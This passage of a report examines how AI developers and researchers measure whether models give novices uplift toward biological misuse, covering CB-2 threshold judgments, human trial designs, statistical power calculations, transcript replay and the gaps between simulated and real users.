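The new definition is clearer, but it leaves out a large part of what worries people. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially raise their chances of success. It also thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. Mythos 5 still fell below the threshold, mainly because it was weak at generating new ideas and at strategic judgment. A model can therefore help a team a lot without crossing CB-2, as long as the team still needs its specialist.

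It is also unclear what result would count as crossing the threshold. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rule was to treat the expert ratings as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4. The system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 use the same scale but don't repeat the rule. They list weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying.

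Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross CB-2, but he wants to know what higher number would have changed the decision. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then making an intuitive judgment, although he thinks most of the decisions are good. Amazon's trial shows that a developer can set numerical criteria before it sees the results.

Anthropic relies on judgment because, it argues, its automated tests are necessary but not sufficient. They have time limits and may miss general improvements that make research more productive, which suggests that they understate the risk. Its other two reasons suggest that the tests could overstate the risk. Models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, so Anthropic gives less weight to impressive results from short periods of use, and even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most out of a model.

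A fixed threshold can also be a poor guide, since the fivefold threshold of 2025 may have been impossible to reach. But a company that sets no threshold in advance can always find a remaining weakness, and outsiders can't tell whether better results would have changed its conclusion.

Independent checks would help with this, but they are less developed for biology than for other risks. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release, but only for its ability to automate AI research. Anthropic conducted biological red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. In later tests, the consultancy Deloitte ran a panel of experts for Mythos 5, and Frontier Design Group took part in the 16-hour exercises.

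But Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.1 include no outside verdict on whether the model crosses CB-2. Readers can find the company's conclusion plausible because several groups of testers noticed the same weaknesses, but they can't check the transcripts or the grading. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how transparent and verifiable the company's reporting is and compares it with OpenAI's and Google's, but doesn't evaluate the models.

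Trials with people are also slow and expensive, so developers don't run them for every model. Anthropic tested Opus 5 only with automated methods because it didn't expect the model to be more capable than Mythos 5. This saves experts' time for the models that need it most. But developers are then relying partly on automated tests to decide which models get a closer look, and those tests had failed to distinguish Opus 5 from Mythos 5 on long projects. Skipping trials with people would be a more serious mistake if a model looked ordinary on the automated tests but was unusually good at helping people over several days.

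Mowshowitz doubts that the current approach would detect a sudden jump in capability before release. A new way of using a model could cause such a jump by overcoming the model's usual weaknesses, and people might take longer than 16 hours to find it. Anthropic's decision on CB-2 matters somewhat less because the company restricts access to the most sensitive biology capabilities of Mythos 5 and its successors regardless of that decision. Anthropic can tighten those restrictions after release if users discover something that the trials missed, but only while it controls access to the model.

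## What a test would need to settle the question

Neither Zhang and colleagues' trial nor the eight-week laboratory trial had a group limited to single answers, so neither could isolate the effect of interaction length. A study that did would need more conditions and probably many more people.

### Four ways to try the same task

Suppose researchers fix a set of tasks and one version of one model, then collect four scores.

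| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model, one answer | The model gets the whole task in one message and replies once. |
| Model, many turns | The model works on the task over many messages, with no person judging its answers. |
| People with the internet | Novices do the task without a model. |
| People with the model | Similar novices get the same hours and the internet, plus the model. |

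Uplift is the difference between the two groups of people. The difference between the two model scores shows what extra turns add when no user can misread or ignore an answer. To find out whether a benchmark misjudges what users achieve, one compares people who have the model with the model's single answer. That gap has two parts:

(people with model − model, one answer) = (model, many turns − model, one answer) + (people with model − model, many turns)

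The first part is the effect of length on the model, and the second is what a person adds or loses.

On the molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' trial, people with models scored 25.3%, about 24 points below the 49.2% that the best model's single answers scored. The trial can't show whether that model would have done better or worse over many turns. If it would have scored 60%, the extra turns added 11 points and users lost 35, so a single question understates what the model can offer. If it would have scored 40%, the extra turns took away 9 points and users lost only 15, so a single question overstates what the model can offer.

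The researchers would also have to decide what information each condition contains. If the first message says that the pupil's bean was soft and smelled bad, extra turns only give the model more time to think. If the model has to ask about the bean, the difference between the two model scores also includes the benefit of knowing what to ask. The second version is closer to real use, but the test would need a way to answer the model's questions.

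The published studies each leave out part of this comparison.

| Study | Model, one answer | Model, many turns | People with the internet | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (multiple-choice tests) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues (laboratory) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laban and colleagues (not biology) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bean and colleagues (medicine) | Yes | With a simulated patient | Yes | Yes |

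The British medical trial by Bean and colleagues comes closest to such a test. With simulated patients, scores fell below the models' own by more than half as much as they did with real users. But the simulated patients also chose the final answers, so their mistakes are mixed up with the models'.

A laboratory version is harder because a model can't do the physical work itself. A trained technician could follow the model's instructions exactly, including the bad ones. This would be expensive, and experienced people may find it hard not to correct an obvious mistake.

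### Separating weeks of use from weeks of work

Even with all four conditions, a trial wouldn't show whether longer interactions help people more, because everyone with the model can use it for as long as the trial lasts. Researchers could add a group whose members each get only one answer from the model. For trials that run for weeks, Wang and Baiocchi propose staggered access, in which some people always have the assistance, some never do, and others gain or lose it on different dates.

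Suppose that in week eight, 10% of people who have never had a model can do a task, compared with 15% of those who got one that week and 25% of those who had one from the start. Everyone has spent the same eight weeks in the laboratory, so practice at the bench doesn't explain the differences. Wang and Baiocchi call the 5-point difference between the first two groups the immediate effect and the 10-point difference between the last two the habituation effect, which together make a global effect of 15 points. An ordinary trial measures only the global effect. Claims about extended interaction depend on the habituation effect, which can be negative if people come to trust a model too much or stop paying attention to it.

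The design also measures a "skilling" effect, which is the improvement that remains after people lose access to the model. If people who had the model for seven weeks and then lost it succeed 18% of the time, and people who never had it succeed 10% of the time, the effect is 8 percentage points. For misuse, this is roughly the advantage someone keeps after a company closes their account.

Wang and Baiocchi developed their design for single recommendations from an algorithm that doesn't change during the trial. That excludes language models, though Wang and Baiocchi think the same ideas apply to them. The design also splits participants into more groups than a simple two-group trial, which they note can measure the global effect with fewer people. Needing more people is a serious drawback in a laboratory, where groups have been too small even when there were only two.

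### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it finds a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. To compare two success rates, p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. In the eight-week trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed all three core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, the formula gives

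n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 318

so a trial would need about 320 people per group. The real trial had 76 and 77.

| Assumption | Without model | With model | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 67 |
| Median forecast | 12% | 27% | 106 |
| A gain of 15 points on the actual rate | 6.6% | 21.6% | 81 |
| A doubling of the actual rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | 318 |
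| The trial's later estimate for the core tasks (a factor of 1.32) | 6.6% | 8.7% | about 2,500 |

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power and a one-sided test, so they arrived at about 75 people per group instead of 67. Their sample was large enough for the results they expected, but they calculated afterward that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

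Most of the error in the plan came from the DNA task. Hong and colleagues assumed from pilot simulations that 58.5% of the internet group and 85.5% of the model group would finish it, but only 18% and 16% did. They had expected models to help most on this task, but it was the only one on which the model group did worse. They now suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials to make the success rates used in planning more realistic.

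Whether 76 people per group is too few depends on the size of the effect one wants to detect. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of an uplift that would matter for policy, and a trial only slightly larger than this one could detect it. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Given that result, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. By the formula, a trial with fewer than 50 people per group could detect that 20-point gap. So small laboratory trials can rule out very large effects but can't show that a model makes no difference.

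*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) piloted a protocol with volunteers and argues against seeking statistical power at all. It concludes that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, and that a rich description of how AI changes people's behavior is more useful. The eight-week trial gives this view some support, since the transcripts showed that wrong plans were behind many failures on the DNA task, which a p-value could not have shown. But a description can't show how many of those people would have failed anyway, and a company deciding whether to restrict a model needs at least a rough number.

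### Getting more from the same participants

Researchers can raise statistical power without recruiting more participants by scoring intermediate steps. Detecting a doubling of the odds takes about 400 people per group when 6.6% of the control group succeeds, but about 134 when half of it does. Active Site also says its individual tasks gave more power because their success rates were closer to 50%, but adds that they are less direct measures of whether someone could finish the whole sequence.

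Hong and colleagues also modeled how far each person got. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that having a model helped people reach a later step. Measuring progress is much more informative than counting successes, of which there were only nine in total. But the result depends on how the steps are defined. On the DNA task, many of the people counted as having requested the right materials had also requested wrong ones. A model that gets people started quickly on a bad plan would look helpful on the early steps even if it didn't help them finish. Testers therefore need to define the steps before the trial and check that passing each one brings a person closer to the end.

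Logging answers at intervals shows how results change over time, but Zhang and colleagues' first checkpoint came too late to capture the effect of the model's first reply. If participants also recorded an answer immediately after that reply, researchers could compare each person's later answers with that first one. This is probably the easiest improvement to make to a written trial, though people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. The control group also has to log its answers, or researchers can't tell the benefit of more conversation from the benefit of more thinking.

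Researchers can test new models on the words of real novices by replaying old transcripts. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, found in their reanalysis that advice had become more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. Replaying a transcript takes minutes instead of weeks, and it keeps the vague, incomplete questions that experts leave out of benchmarks.

The method works best for the first message. After that, the new model may ask something the old one didn't, and the user's recorded reply no longer fits. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives "yes" and "that one" as examples of replies that stop making sense when the model changes its question. For example, if the old model asked how often the pupil watered the beans, she might have replied "about twice a week." That reply would make no sense if the new model asked how deep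 she had sown them.

Testers can replay a recorded conversation up to some point and score only a new model's next reply. But the earlier model's mistakes stay in the conversation and can make the new model's answers worse. *SimulatorArena* (2025) adds that scoring single replies to a fixed history misses how a whole conversation goes. A replay also can't show whether the novice would have followed better advice. So although a transcript is good evidence about the quality of a model's advice to novices, it is poor evidence about uplift.

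### Simulated users

A simulated user can reply to any question from the new model. This solves the main problem with transcripts, but only if the simulated user behaves like the people it represents.

The largest comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), in which 451 people and 31 simulators played the user in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of AI agents that handle customer requests. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly, and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real users. This created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

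Testing an AI agent with simulated users can make it look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a benchmark's retail tasks. The simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too weak on hard ones. They also represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English less accurately than they represented other groups. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the error depends on the task and the user.

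Simulators do better at ranking models. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), the SimulatorArena study found that simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants in much the same order as people did. That result covers only math tutoring and document writing. If it also held in biology, a simulator could help a developer decide which of two models gives novices better help over a long conversation. Measuring how much either model helps would also require a believable simulation of someone with only the internet.

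None of these comparisons involved laboratory biology, where a simulated novice has two further problems. A model playing the novice already contains information the novice is supposed to lack, such as why beans rot, and it may reveal a useful detail that a real beginner wouldn't think to mention. It also has no real beans to observe, so someone has to decide in advance what result to give it after each piece of advice, including wrong advice.

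The paper on business agents advises testers to validate a simulated user before relying on its conversations, as they would any measuring instrument. Testers could do this using the results of the eight-week trial. A simulated novice talking to the same mid-2025 models should choose the wrong DNA pieces about as often as the real participants did. A simulator that nearly always chose the right ones would be too skilled to represent a novice.

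### Rules for trials of AI

Researchers who want to run a trial have several sets of guidelines, but none quite fits. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI cover medical trials and assume the treatment stays largely the same. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, mainly covers benchmarks but includes provisional advice on uplift studies. It asks researchers to state what their sample has enough power to show, and warns that incentives can greatly affect how well participants perform.

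*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology and other fields. For new claims about the effects of AI, it lowers the usual significance threshold from p < 0.05 to p < 0.005. Judging by its confidence interval, the gain on written tasks in Zhang and colleagues' trial would easily meet this threshold, but the laboratory trial's cell culture result among people who followed the attendance rules (p = 0.025) would not. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 540 people per group under the stricter threshold, instead of 320.

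According to the same guidelines, testing an interaction takes about four times the sample of a main effect. Whether weeks of use help scientists more than novices is an interaction. Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed, so if the difference between the two groups is half as large as the main effect, the sample has to be 16 times as large as for the main effect, which is not feasible in a laboratory trial.

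A test would also need to keep the control group away from AI. In the eight-week trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI tools, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. The problem is likely to grow, because search engines now include AI answers and participants can use a chatbot at home. If one in ten people in the control group got the full benefit of a model, the measured difference would shrink by a tenth, and the trial would need about 23% more people to detect it.

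The guidelines also recommend fixing the model version for the whole trial. Active Site chose not to, and gave participants Claude Opus 4.1 with only four days left. Updating the models kept the trial closer to what people outside it could use, but the result reflects a changing mix of models. Fixing the version would have given a clearer result, but for a model that was becoming outdated. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves trials, and they come with a request for expert review and pilot tests before anyone uses them to guide policy.

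### A trial can outlast the model

Righetti drew five lessons from helping to run the laboratory trial. Long trials don't fit release schedules, skilled staff are harder to find than money, other threats will need more difficult trials, trials have their own weaknesses, and companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial took eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out in that time. Righetti therefore proposes in-depth trials about twice a year instead of one before each release. Developers could use the results to judge how far to trust the benchmarks they run on every model in between. This is sensible, though with two trials a year it would take a long time to establish how benchmark scores relate to uplift. He also mentions a "continuous" trial, in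 which new participants keep joining as new models appear. That could reveal a trend, but few participants would use any one model.

His proposal depends on being able to reverse a decision. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its benchmark results indicated, the company can tighten the safeguards if it runs the model itself. It can't do so for copies people have already downloaded, so the evidence for downloadable models has to come before release.

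The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A trial with 640 participants would cost about $8 million at the same cost per person, but less in practice because many costs are fixed. Righetti thinks staffing is a tighter limit than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Trials with teams of experts will be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and work on dual-use subjects needs closer oversight.

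The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Righetti suspects that recent filters for dangerous content took teams of engineers months to develop, and they need further testing with real customers to reduce wrongful refusals. If a company waited for such a result before starting work on a filter, the filter would address the risks of a model from the year before.
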